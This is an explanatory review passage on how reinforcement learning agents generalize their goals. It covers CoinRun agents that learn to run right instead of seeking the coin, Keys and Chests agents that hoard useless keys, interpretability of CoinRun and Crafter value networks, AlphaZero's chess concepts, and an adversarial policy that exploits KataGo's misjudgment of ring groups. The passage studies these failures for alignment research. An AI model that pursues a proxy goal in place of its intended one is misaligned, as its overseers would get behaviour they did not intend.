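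The first term rewards the model for reaching the goal. The second, the entropy, is largest when $p$ is one half, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The constant $\tau$ sets the balance between them. The slope of $J$ reaches zero when the goal's value is $1/\tau$, and every step before that changes $w$ in the same direction, $S^{T}\phi$. If the stage starts at $w_0$ and runs to its end, the result is

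$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\, S^{T}\phi$$

The numerator is the value the goal needs minus the value it already has. The next stage starts from the new $w$. If the maze also contains an unrewarded object, the simulation lowers the value of that object's features too.

When learning about one feature does not affect the others, each of the goal's features makes up a share of the shortfall in proportion to its strength. In an invented example, $\tau$ is 0.5, so a trained goal needs a value of 2. The strengths are 2 for red, 2 for diamond and 6 for cross, and all values start at zero.

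In the first stage, the agent trains on a red diamond. The shortfall is 2, and red and diamond gain 1 each. In the second stage, it trains on a red cross, which already has a value of 1 because it is red. The shortfall is now 1, and red gains 0.25 and cross gains 0.75. Diamond keeps its value of 1.

| Training history (invented example) | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
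| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

Suppose these agents then meet a blue diamond and a blue cross, and blue has a value of 0. The agent that trained only on the red cross picks the blue cross 69% of the time. The agent that trained on the diamond first picks the blue diamond 47% of the time, the blue cross 36% of the time and neither 17% of the time, although its latest goal was a cross. The example reproduces all the effects of training history. The value of diamonds persists, red grows stronger, and the cross gains less value because red already has some. Psychologists call this last effect blocking in animals. Brown and Young note that their method closely resembles the Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic account of animal conditioning that also predicts blocking.

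In the real method, the researchers adjust $S$, $\tau$ and a common starting value, 57 numbers in all, until the simulated choices match the recorded choices of the 298 agents as closely as possible. The fitted strengths were about 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. Red was stronger than the diamond, which matches the red-diamond agent's choices.

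### How well the predictions hold up

The fitted model picked the object that the agent reached more often in 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. The figure fell to 79.03% when the researchers recalculated the percentages without the episodes in which an agent reached neither object. The recalculation cannot change the model's pick for any pair, so the drop must come from a change in which pairs are counted. The recalculation probably adds many pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object, because excluding the other episodes makes a small difference look large. The lower figure is fairer to compare with the Elo scores' 89.73%, which also covers only choices between the two objects. The Elo scores had the advantage of being based on each agent's own choices on other pairs.

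These figures come from the data used to fit the model, but it did almost as well on training histories that the researchers held back. Its average error on those was 0.153, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when predicted and observed frequencies match. Predicting all three outcomes as equally likely gave 0.368. When the researchers fitted the model only on agents with one stage of training and used it to predict those with two, the error rose to 0.185, still about half that of equal guessing. A version that used only the last goal had an error of 0.264 on the same test, so information about the earlier stage improves the predictions considerably.

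The order of the stages seems to matter less. A version of the model that treated both goals as if the agent had trained on them together had an error of 0.155 on the held-back histories, almost the same as the full model's. Brown and Young conclude that order explains only a small part of the variation in preferences, and that their model may not fully capture its effect.

The model also assumes that the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of cross, so it would not fit an agent that liked red crosses but disliked other red things. The experiments covered only mazes, PPO, one type of network and at most two stages. To use the method on a new kind of agent, a researcher would first have to train many such agents and record their choices.

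### Keys that open nothing

Besides the colour or shape of a rewarded object, an agent can come to prefer a separate object that it needs to get the reward. Langosco and colleagues studied this in Keys and Chests, a maze game they adapted from a Procgen game. The agent collects keys by touching them, and its inventory of keys appears in the top right corner of the screen. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and uses up one key. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests.

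The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key led to a reward. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though the extra keys earned nothing and collecting them delayed the remaining rewards. Occasionally it also tried to collect the keys in the inventory display and spent the rest of the episode on this, leaving chests unopened.

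Picking up a key brings no reward itself, but PPO can reinforce it because it raises the critic's forecast of future reward, as jumping over a saw does in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect keys because keys give it more frequent feedback than chests do. Where chests are plentiful, an agent that pursues keys and opens the chests it passes will do well.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the same problem in their own version of the game. The ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the exceptional ones had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most 3 chests in either kind of level, so an exceptional level has 7 surplus keys. With ordinary training, agents collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training levels were exceptional, which is about the same share as in the task with cheese in the corner.

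*Monster Gridworld*, a game in *Goal Misgeneralization*, has a similar intermediate object, the shield. An agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. Shields bring no reward, but when a monster runs into an agent with a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always useful. In tests of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, even though this meant fewer apples. Another agent trained on episodes of 100 steps and had experienced mazes without monsters. Once the monsters were gone, it picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

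### A value or an order of play?

There are several possible explanations for why the agent collects surplus keys. It may value keys whether or not it can use them. It may follow a rule such as "keys first, then chests", which worked well in training and never required it to count. Or it may pursue chests but overestimate how much another key will help. *Goal Misgeneralization* defines a goal by behaviour and does not require the system to represent or "desire" it, so by that definition the agent could have the goal of collecting keys in any of these cases.

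The order in which the agent collects keys and opens chests is only weak evidence that it values keys, because an agent following a "keys first" rule would also collect all the keys before going to the last chest. Opening a few chests along the way is not evidence against the rule, because a chest opens automatically when the agent reaches it with a key.

The agent gives up real rewards to chase the keys shown in its inventory display. It might do this because it values keys, or because it follows the rule "keys first, then chests" and treats the pictures in the corner as keys it has not yet collected, so it never moves on to the chests. In either case, the appearance of a key can steer the agent when there is nothing to pick up. An agent with an accurate estimate of each key's usefulness would ignore the display.

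The display is also a poor indicator of reward, unlike some other displays on game screens. It shows how many keys the agent holds, and opening a chest removes one, so the number in the corner falls just as the reward arrives. An agent that wanted to see signs of reward would therefore have no reason to seek a full inventory.

The results with shields are some evidence against a strict order. On average, the agent trained on short episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on long episodes, but it did not always put shields before apples. This looks more like a graded attraction than a fixed sequence, although the average could also hide differences in its behaviour between episodes.

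A more direct test would place an agent holding one key near a chest, with a second key at varying distances. An agent following a strict "keys first" rule would go to the second key however far away it was, while one that weighs the value of keys against reward should choose the chest once the key is far enough away. The experimenter could then vary how many keys the agent already holds. If the agent stopped collecting keys once it had enough for all the chests, that would show that it tracks what keys are for.

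## What does the value network of a CoinRun agent respond to?

An agent that runs past a coin might still have a critic that predicts reward from coins. A PPO policy picks its actions without using the critic, so the agent's behaviour is not enough to determine what the critic has learned. Researchers have therefore examined the critic directly, by tracing its predictions back to objects on the screen and by comparing its output on images with and without a coin.

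The most detailed study of this kind used the original version of CoinRun, without moving the coin. An interpretability team trained a network on it for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as Langosco and colleagues trained theirs, and the network failed only about 1 level in 200. The network takes in a single image and outputs a value estimate and nine numbers that set the probabilities of the nine actions. Since only the coin brings reward, the value estimate can be read as the chance of finishing the level, discounted for the time it will take.

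### Tracing a forecast back to objects

The early layers of such a network are convolutional. Each one scans the image with a set of small filters and produces a grid of numbers for each filter, called a channel, which records how strongly the filter responds at each position. The team worked with the third of five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, because they found the others much harder to interpret.

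The value estimate for an image $x$ is $V(x) = F(A(x))$, where $A(x)$ is this layer's activations and $F$ is the rest of the network. A simple form of attribution multiplies each activation by the slope of $F$ at that point. This can mislead when the slope changes as the activation grows. For example, if the output rises with an activation up to 1 and then stays flat, the slope at an activation of 3 is zero. The simple method therefore gives the activation no credit, although it produced the whole output.

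The team used a method called integrated gradients, which avoids this problem. It scales all the activations up from zero to their actual levels and averages the slope along the way:

$$\text{attribution}(x) = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 afterwards, so the activation's entry is $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, the full output. In general, the entries add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, so the method divides the forecast, minus the fixed baseline $F(0)$, among the activations. A positive entry means that the activation raises the forecast, and a negative entry means that it lowers it.

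This still leaves one share for every channel at every position, which is too many to read. To reduce them, the team computed attributions for a few thousand frames and arranged them in a matrix $M$, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorization then looks for two smaller matrices with no negative entries whose product is close to the original:

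$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a fixed mixture of channels, and $W$ gives the amount of each mixture at each position. Neither matrix has negative entries, so the mixtures cannot cancel each other out, which tends to make them easier to interpret. Attributions can be negative, so the team entered their positive and negative parts as separate rows. Each mixture consisted almost entirely of one channel, so in practice the method picked out the channels with the most influence on the forecast. The team named each one from the image patches where it responded most strongly.

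### Coins, enemies and a false coin

With four groups, the features corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and either the agent or an enemy moving right. Coins usually raised the value estimate and enemies usually lowered it. The labels are approximate. The original game shows the agent's speed as two grey squares in the top left corner of the image, and the coin feature also responded strongly to the one that turns white when the agent runs right at full speed.

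To find mistakes, the team searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had predicted. At one such moment, the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background that had appeared next to a wall. At another, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% because the buzzsaw feature responded to the agent's grey-blue figure crouching against a mottled background. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour.

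The size of the first jump in the value estimate suggests how much a coin contributes. For an agent that is certain to finish, with a discount factor of 0.999, an estimate of 95% corresponds to a coin about 51 steps away and 98% to a coin about 20 steps away. The false coin changed the estimate about as much as a sign that the end of the level was near, such as a long wall on an ordinary level.

Attribution cannot fully separate the effect of the coin from that of the wall at the end of the level. The team recognised this when they tried to explain why some features had the opposite sign to the one they expected. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point each for the coin and the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same estimate on every training level, so a positive attribution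 to the coin does not show what the network would estimate for a coin somewhere else.

### Removing a feature

The team checked their labels by removing features from the network. If $v$ is the direction in the 32-channel space that corresponds to a feature, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

deletes whatever lies along $v$ and leaves everything else alone. They multiplied the next layer's weights by $P$, so that later layers no longer received the feature. They then ran each edited network on 10,000 levels and counted what killed the agent.

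| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit mainly increased deaths from the hazard it targeted. Deaths from enemies moving right also rose after the second edit, perhaps because enemies can turn around.

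The edited layer feeds both the value estimate and the action probabilities. The team had found the buzzsaw feature through its effect on the value estimate, but the extra deaths come from the agent's actions, so the policy must also rely on the feature. When the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited network lost 32.20% of levels to them. Removing the feature produced only about 39% of the increase in deaths that invisible buzzsaws caused, so other channels must also carry information about buzzsaws. Repeated editing raised this share to at most about 50% before it damaged the agent's other skills.

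They removed only these two features. Removing the coin feature as well would have tested whether the policy needs it to finish a level. The policy may not need it on ordinary levels, because an agent that keeps going right will run into the coin anyway.

### A critic that learns how long is left

When the team trained the same kind of network on a fixed set of only 100 levels, the features changed completely. The value estimate rose smoothly from the start of a level to the end, which suggests the network had memorised how many steps remained. It based its value estimate on background objects that have no effect on the game.

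The team varied the number of training levels and trained two networks for each number. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's eight main features made sense. A feature made sense if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and had a plausible effect on the value estimate. The table gives the averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
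|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The judgements were subjective. At 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of a network's features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. The researchers could partly guess the number of levels from how smoothly the value estimate rose. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The team treated the results as an illustration, but the difference between 1,000 and 10,000 levels is large.

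*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) explains why a critic would use the background. It compares two levels of Ninja, another Procgen game. Their opening screens show the same layout in different colours. The best action in both is to move right, but the agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so the opening screen of the shorter level has a higher value. Because the layouts are the same, a critic can predict both values accurately only by recognising the level, for example by its black or blue background.

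Their measurements fit this account. In one Ninja level, the value estimate rose almost in a straight line from start to finish for a PPO agent trained on 200 levels, but not for one trained on 10,000. In the games Plunder and Maze, agents trained on more levels had less accurate critics but played new levels better. Memorising each level becomes harder when there are thousands of them, so the critic has to rely on cues that all the levels share.

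A critic can therefore assign a high value to a patch of background, as it does to a coin, because both help predict when the reward will arrive. In CoinRun with 100,000 training levels, the background no longer helps much with this prediction, but the coin and the end wall still do.

### With and without the coin

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) first reported the moved-coin experiment. Its expanded version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, includes a test of which cue the critic uses. The researchers compared the critic's average output on images with and without a coin in view, using 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels.

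The value network's output was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else. At every stage, the presence of a coin made no significant difference. Koch and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to assign value to reaching the end of the level instead of to the coin.

The researchers also computed the gradient of the value estimate at each pixel, which measures how sensitive the estimate is to that pixel. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws stood out occasionally, and the researchers accept that the coin may still have mattered somewhat. The signs of the gradients were hard to interpret, and buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate. The comparison of the 950 images is better evidence because it measures the value network's output directly, without relying on a method for attributing that output to parts of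 the image.

Averaging over many images could still obscure a small effect, or one that appears only in certain settings, such as the 3-point rise in the other network's estimate when the false coin appeared beside a wall. But the test does rule out a critic whose forecast depends mainly on seeing a coin.

Training did little to make the critic track the coin, because predictions based on the wall were just as accurate. PPO critics can track objects more closely in other games. For example, *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) reports that in Crafter, the value the critic assigns to a visible diamond depends on whether the agent has an iron pickaxe.

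### The dispute over the coin feature

The interpretability team found a coin feature that raised the value estimate, but in the test with 950 images, coins made no difference to the estimate. The two groups studied different networks, so the results may differ because only the interpretability team's agent had learned to pursue coins.

The researchers who moved the coin checked this by running the interpretability team's published network on their own levels. It behaved just like their agents, ignoring the moved coin. A network can therefore have a feature that detects coins and raises the value estimate on ordinary levels, even though its policy does not go to the coin when the coin has been moved.

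They then applied the interpretability team's tools to levels where the coin had been moved. The coin generally no longer received any positive attribution. Several features now responded to coins mixed with other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground, whereas one feature had clearly detected coins on ordinary levels. The researchers called these results somewhat inconclusive. They also plotted the value estimate over one complete episode. It rose far more as the agent approached the right-hand wall than at any point where the coin might have caused the rise.

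The interpretability study's lead author agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with the analysis of the features. The published network was trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the levels with moved coins came from the slightly different Procgen version, which lacks the grey speed squares. The test levels therefore differed from the training levels in more than the coin's position. This could affect the behavioural check as well as the feature analysis, although agents trained on the Procgen version also ignore moved coins.

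A second objection was that the researchers used the levels with moved coins both to find the most important feature directions and to measure the attributions. If the coin's influence had weakened without disappearing, the coin direction might have dropped out of the selection, and the analysis would have missed the remaining influence. The lead author suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring the attributions on those with moved coins.

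Even a real fall in attribution could have two causes. The early layers might respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, which would mean the network partly fails to recognise it. Or the later layers might give the same response less weight, which would mean the network recognises the coin but predicts less reward from it. The lead author expected a mixture of both. Measuring the coin channel's activation separately from its effect on the value estimate would distinguish the two.

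The image patches that define a feature can also be misleading, because they show only its strongest responses. A feature that gives coins a small weight may have coins in most of its top examples but respond to something else for most of a level. The mixed features on the changed levels may therefore be weak evidence of how the network detects coins.

These objections don't apply to the test with the 950 images, which used no feature directions, but they leave open whether the interpretability team's critic still responds to a coin in the middle of a level. If it does, then because the policy does not respond to moved coins, this would be a second case of a critic and a policy with different targets. The clearest case so far is the test with the permeable end wall.

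### Through the wall

If the critic assigns its highest value to the end wall, a policy that followed the critic should stay at the wall or return to it after passing through. In Koch and colleagues' permeable-wall test, the agent did neither in any of the 114 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the true rate of staying or returning is very likely below 3%.

In a typical episode, the value estimate peaked around the 35th step, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin would normally be. The estimate then fell while the agent kept moving right.

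The critic's peak at the wall is better evidence of what it learned to value than its lower output beyond the wall. The critic was trained on many images of the agent beside the wall just before the reward, so its peak there reflects what it learned in training. It was never trained on images of the area beyond the wall, so its lower output there may only be a reaction to an unfamiliar image. The policy was not trained on that area either, but it consistently moved the agent right.

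Koch and colleagues say the policy learned a proxy of a proxy. The critic learned to value the wall instead of the coin, and the policy, which learned partly from the critic's forecasts, learned to move in a particular direction instead of seeking the wall. They point out that a policy could go wrong in this way even if its critic had learned the true value of every state.

### How one network can have two targets

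In both groups' agents, the policy and the critic share most of one network. The interpretability team's network shares everything up to a final layer that turns 512 numbers into the ten outputs. If $h(x)$ is the list of 512 numbers for an image $x$, the value estimate and the score for an action $a$ are

$$V(x) = w_V \cdot h(x) + b_V, \qquad \ell_a(x) = w_a \cdot h(x) + b_a$$

The network converts the nine scores into probabilities. The value and policy outputs use the same 512 numbers but have separate weights, $w_V$ and $w_a$. Training adjusts $w_V$ to make the forecasts accurate and $w_a$ to make actions with a positive advantage more likely. No part of the objective requires the policy to favor the states to which the critic assigns the highest values.

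In an invented example, one entry of $h$ is 1 when the end wall is just ahead and 0 otherwise. The value estimate is 6 plus 3.9 times this entry, and the score for "right" is high whatever the entry is. Both outputs work well on ordinary levels, because the value estimate rises to 9.9 at the wall and the agent runs into the coin. Once the agent passes through a permeable wall, the entry returns to 0 and the value estimate falls back to 6, but the score for "right" stays the same, so the agent keeps moving right.

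If the agent had walked through the wall during training, the critic's one-step error would have been $0 + 0.999 \times 6 - 9.9$, or about −3.9, and PPO would have made that move less likely. But the wall was solid throughout training, and the network no longer learns during the test, so the drop in predicted value doesn't affect what the agent does.

The two outputs also need different information. In the Ninja levels, for example, the critic needs information about the length of the level, while the policy only needs the information that the way forward is to the right. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) trained PPO agents on the Procgen games with separate networks for the policy and the critic. They estimated how much information the internal activations carried about several quantities,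 compared with a shared network.

The critic and the policy each specialised in what its own task required. The critic's activations carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, while the policy's carried 20% less. The policy's activations carried 23% more information about the action the agent had just taken, while the critic's carried 48% less.

Garcin and colleagues give an example in which the best possible critic would be useless for choosing actions. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The value of a state depends on how many parts are left, so a network that kept only what it needed to predict the value would discard the information needed to choose the right action, which is whether the current part is defective.

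With separate networks, the critic can influence the policy only through the advantages it helps to compute. The policy was not trained to predict value, but its activations still carried 37% more information about value than a shared network's did. Garcin and colleagues found that this was because the critic had steered the agent towards situations whose images contained more of this information, not because the policy had become better at extracting it.

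## Do value networks in richer games track usable objects or the reward that remains?

In CoinRun, collecting the coin ends the level, so the critic never needs to estimate the value of a coin after the agent has earned the reward for it. In a richer game, an object may be useless without the right tool, or may give a reward only once. Researchers can then check whether a critic responds to the object itself, to whether the agent can use it, or to how much reward is left.

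*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* did this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In each episode, the agent explores a new map, gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or eating a plant, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only the first time it completes each one in an episode. Many achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, mining iron requires a stone pickaxe, and mining a diamond requires an iron one.

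The agent also receives a reward of 0.1 for each health point it recovers and -0.1 for each one it loses. It has at most 9 health points. It loses them when it runs out of food, water or energy, and creatures can also injure it. The agent dies and the episode ends when its health reaches zero.

### Changing one element of a state

The researchers froze a PPO agent's network after 10 billion training steps and recorded 10,000 episodes. The agent receives the map and its inventory as symbols instead of pixels, so the researchers could remove a pickaxe, for example, and leave the rest of the state unchanged. They then compared the critic's value estimates for the original and changed states.

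Each test compares the critic's estimates with the order they should follow if the critic has learned a particular rule of the game. The score is the share of states in which the estimates follow that order. In the diamond test, each state has four versions, with or without a diamond in view and with or without an iron pickaxe in the inventory. The critic passes if it gives its highest estimate to the version with both.

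| Test | Expected ordering | States | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Highest with a diamond in view and an iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.61% |
| Iron | Highest with iron in view and a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.67% |
| Plant | Higher when the plant is ripe, so the agent can eat it | 1,883 | 99.31% |
| Water | Visible water adds most when the agent is thirsty and in poor health | 9,473 | 82.25% |
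| Food | A visible cow adds most when the agent is hungry and in poor health | 9,692 | 83.24% |

A critic that ordered the versions at random would score 25% in the diamond and iron tests and 50% in the plant test, so these scores are well above chance. The scores also rose during training as the agent got better at collecting each object.

However, a critic could pass the diamond test without learning that mining a diamond takes a pickaxe. For example, it might estimate 0.4 with neither object and add 0.5 for any diamond and 0.3 for any iron pickaxe. The version with both would then rank first at 1.2, even though the diamond adds the same amount whether or not the agent can mine it. Separate bonuses like these are unlikely to explain the result, because a fuller inventory generally lowers the tested critic's estimate. The pickaxe probably raises the estimate only when there is a diamond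 to mine.

The water test measures this kind of dependence directly. For health $h$ and an internal water level $w$, the researchers calculated how much visible water adds to the estimate:

$$\Delta(h, w) = V(h, w, \text{water}) - V(h, w, \text{no water})$$

The critic passes if $\Delta(2,0)$ is positive and larger than $\Delta(2,9)$, $\Delta(9,0)$ and $\Delta(9,9)$. At low health, visible water added more value for a thirsty agent than for one that had just drunk its fill in 98.47% of states. Health had a less consistent effect. For a thirsty agent, water added more value at low health than at full health in 85.63% of states. Only the first drink earns an achievement, and the critic seems to have learned that water after that matters only because it keeps the agent healthy and alive.

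The diamond, iron and plant states all came from just before the agent first collected or ate the object, so these tests cover only objects within reach. The researchers replaced diamonds and iron with stone, which the agent can also mine, so the replacement was not completely neutral.

### A fuller inventory lowers the estimate

The critic's estimate started high in each episode and fell towards zero as the agent completed achievements. In one plotted episode, the agent had almost everything except a diamond by step 300, and the estimate stayed very low until the agent found one at step 610. This agent has no memory and does not see a list of its completed achievements, so the critic must get information about progress from something else in the current state.

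The researchers suspected that the inventory affected the critic's value estimates. To test this, they took two states from each of the 10,000 episodes, one a fifth of the way through and one four fifths of the way through, and swapped their inventories. In 89.1% of the pairs, both states had a lower estimate with the later inventory than with the earlier one. They concluded that the critic uses the inventory to gauge how much of the game's limited reward the agent has already collected.

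The inventory is therefore a reward readout, and for this critic more items mean less reward to come. The swap also shows that the critic relies on this readout rather than on the true amount of reward left. Its estimate usually went up when the inventory was emptied late in an episode, even though old achievements can't earn reward again because the game keeps its own record of them. Emptying the inventory can even make a diamond harder to get, because the agent would have to remake its tools.

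This does not mean that the agent wants an empty inventory. An accurate estimate should fall when the agent collects a reward that it cannot earn again. In an invented example, the estimate is 8.0 before the agent makes its first stone pickaxe and 7.3 afterwards. With this agent's discount factor of 0.99, the one-step error is

$$\delta = 1 + 0.99 \times 7.3 - 8.0 \approx 0.23$$

The error is positive even though the estimate fell, so PPO makes the action more likely. This fits the agent's behaviour, since by this point in training it was making an iron pickaxe in about 97% of episodes. An agent that preferred to carry nothing would be unlikely to do that.

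The results for diamonds and for the inventory are also compatible. A diamond that the agent can mine is part of the reward that remains, and a tool it has already made usually means that it has already collected one reward. To test whether the critic tracks usable objects or the remaining reward, the researchers could show it a diamond within reach when the inventory already contains one. Its estimate should rise if it tracks usable objects, but not if it tracks the remaining reward. All the diamond states in the study came from before the agent's first diamond, so they cannot show which one the critic tracks.

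### Why most episodes end in lava

The agent ended 69.0% of the recorded episodes by walking into lava, which kills it at once but does not reduce its reward. It did this in 78.0% of episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64.2% of episodes where it had not.

The paper explains this with the discounting of later rewards. Suppose an agent with every achievement loses a health point at step $D$ and recovers it at a later step $U$. The two changes in health are worth

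$$-0.1\,\gamma^{D-1} + 0.1\,\gamma^{U-1}$$

The total is always negative when $\gamma$ is below 1, because the recovery comes later and is discounted more. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $D = 1$ and $U = 26$, the total is $-0.1 + 0.078 = -0.022$. If the agent never recovers the point, it loses the full 0.1. Lava is worth exactly zero, so it is better than continuing whenever the agent can expect to lose more than it gains.

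Achievements still available can outweigh this, but not if they are distant or unlikely. A diamond the agent is certain to collect in 100 steps is worth about 0.37. A one-in-ten chance of collecting it is worth only 0.037, which two health losses like the one above would cancel out.

PPO can teach the agent to enter lava when the critic's estimate is negative. If the estimate is −0.05, entering lava brings no reward then or later, so the one-step error is $0 - (-0.05) = +0.05$, and PPO makes entering lava more likely in similar states. The critic's estimate was negative just before 71.84% of lava entries. Food, water or energy was at two or below in 99.2% of cases, although the agent was still at full health in 57.2%. The agent usually entered lava when it was about to start losing health.

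The paper calls states with negative estimates "depressed" and compares the agent to people who have lost their sense of meaning. The rewards and the discount factor can explain the behaviour without this comparison. The estimates also depend on the behaviour, because a critic predicts the reward the agent will earn with its current policy. If the agent is likely to walk into lava soon, the critic should predict little reward even when the map still contains a diamond.

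The researchers trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for any death, including death in lava. This agent stopped killing itself and did significantly better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant. The first agent had therefore given up achievements it could have learned to reach. It may still have been doing well by the discounted measure it was trained on, since a diamond 500 steps away is worth less than 0.01. The researchers used only one random seed for each agent, so we don't know how often other agents would learn to enter lava.

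### Explaining an estimate does not explain behaviour

The lava endings are evidence about what the agent does, but the tests with changed states measure only the critic's output. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows why this difference matters. In game theory, Shapley values divide the result of a joint effort among its contributors. Applied to a value estimate, they measure how much the estimate changes when one feature of the state is revealed, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed.

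Their first example is a small grid with two rows of two squares and a goal beyond the top row. Every move costs 1, reaching the goal brings 10, and the best move is always north. The return is therefore 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top row. If the agent is equally likely to be in any of the four squares, the average is 8.5. For an agent in the bottom row, the Shapley value of knowing the row is

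$$\phi_{\text{row}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(8 - 8.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(8 - 8.5) = -0.5$$

The first term is the effect of learning the row when the column is unknown, and the second is the effect when it is known. The row affects the prediction but not what the agent does or how well it does, because the agent should go north wherever it is.

Conversely, a feature can contribute nothing to an agent's predicted value and still affect how well it plays. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value is zero in every position. The Shapley value of every square is then zero too, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. An agent that could not see those two marks might well lose.

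According to Beechey and colleagues, both problems arise because the calculation hides a feature from the value estimate but assumes that the agent can still see it when it acts. They propose measuring how the agent's actual performance changes when it has to act without the feature. In the grid, this correctly gives the row a contribution of zero.

The Crafter tests also change the critic's input without letting the agent play on from the changed state, although they do not use Shapley values. To test whether the inventory affects behaviour in the same way, researchers could empty it after the agent completes every achievement and let the agent continue. If the agent went back to making tools that no longer earn reward, its policy would also be using the inventory to determine what is left to do.

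### Chess pieces and the result of the game

Board games provide a different kind of evidence because some programs that play them use value estimates to choose moves, which a trained PPO agent does not do. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Its network outputs suggested moves and a prediction of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. During play, a search procedure uses both outputs to find promising continuations.

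McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined which features of a chess position predict the value output. They first used only the pieces. For each position, they listed the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens as a vector $c$, and fitted weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

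came as close as possible to AlphaZero's estimate. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, as the network's own last step does. After about 128,000 of the 1 million training steps, the weights had settled near the values that chess players conventionally give the pieces, where a pawn counts as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. Nobody had given AlphaZero these values, and capturing a piece earns no reward in itself.

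In the fitted formula, how much a piece adds to the estimate depends on the rest of the position. Suppose the weight is 0.2 for a pawn and 1.8 for a queen, and $b$ is zero. In an otherwise even position, an extra pawn raises the estimate from 0 to about 0.20. For a player who is already a queen ahead, it raises the estimate from 0.95 to 0.96. The pawn adds less because the player is already very likely to win.

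The researchers then fitted AlphaZero's estimate using broader measures from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Material, a measure of the pieces each side has, began to predict the estimate after about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) became important after about 32,000. The amount of space each side controls began to matter late in training and had a fairly small weight.

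AlphaZero's play changed in a similar order. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, studied games between versions from different stages of training before he saw these results. He judged that AlphaZero had only a crude grasp of material at 16,000 steps and a solid grasp at 32,000, and that the main improvement by 64,000 was in king safety. This agreement makes it more likely that the measures reflect something AlphaZero uses when it plays. But the fit shows only correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge about their methods. A side with an extra queen usually also has more threats and more mobility, and the network could be responding to any of these.

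### Go positions that strong networks misjudge

In Go, players place stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. A value network therefore has to predict which groups will survive. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, and found a kind of group that KataGo evaluates very inaccurately. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it.

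This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, which was using a search setting that the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players. Yet the opponent plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. In a typical loss, KataGo's value output put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

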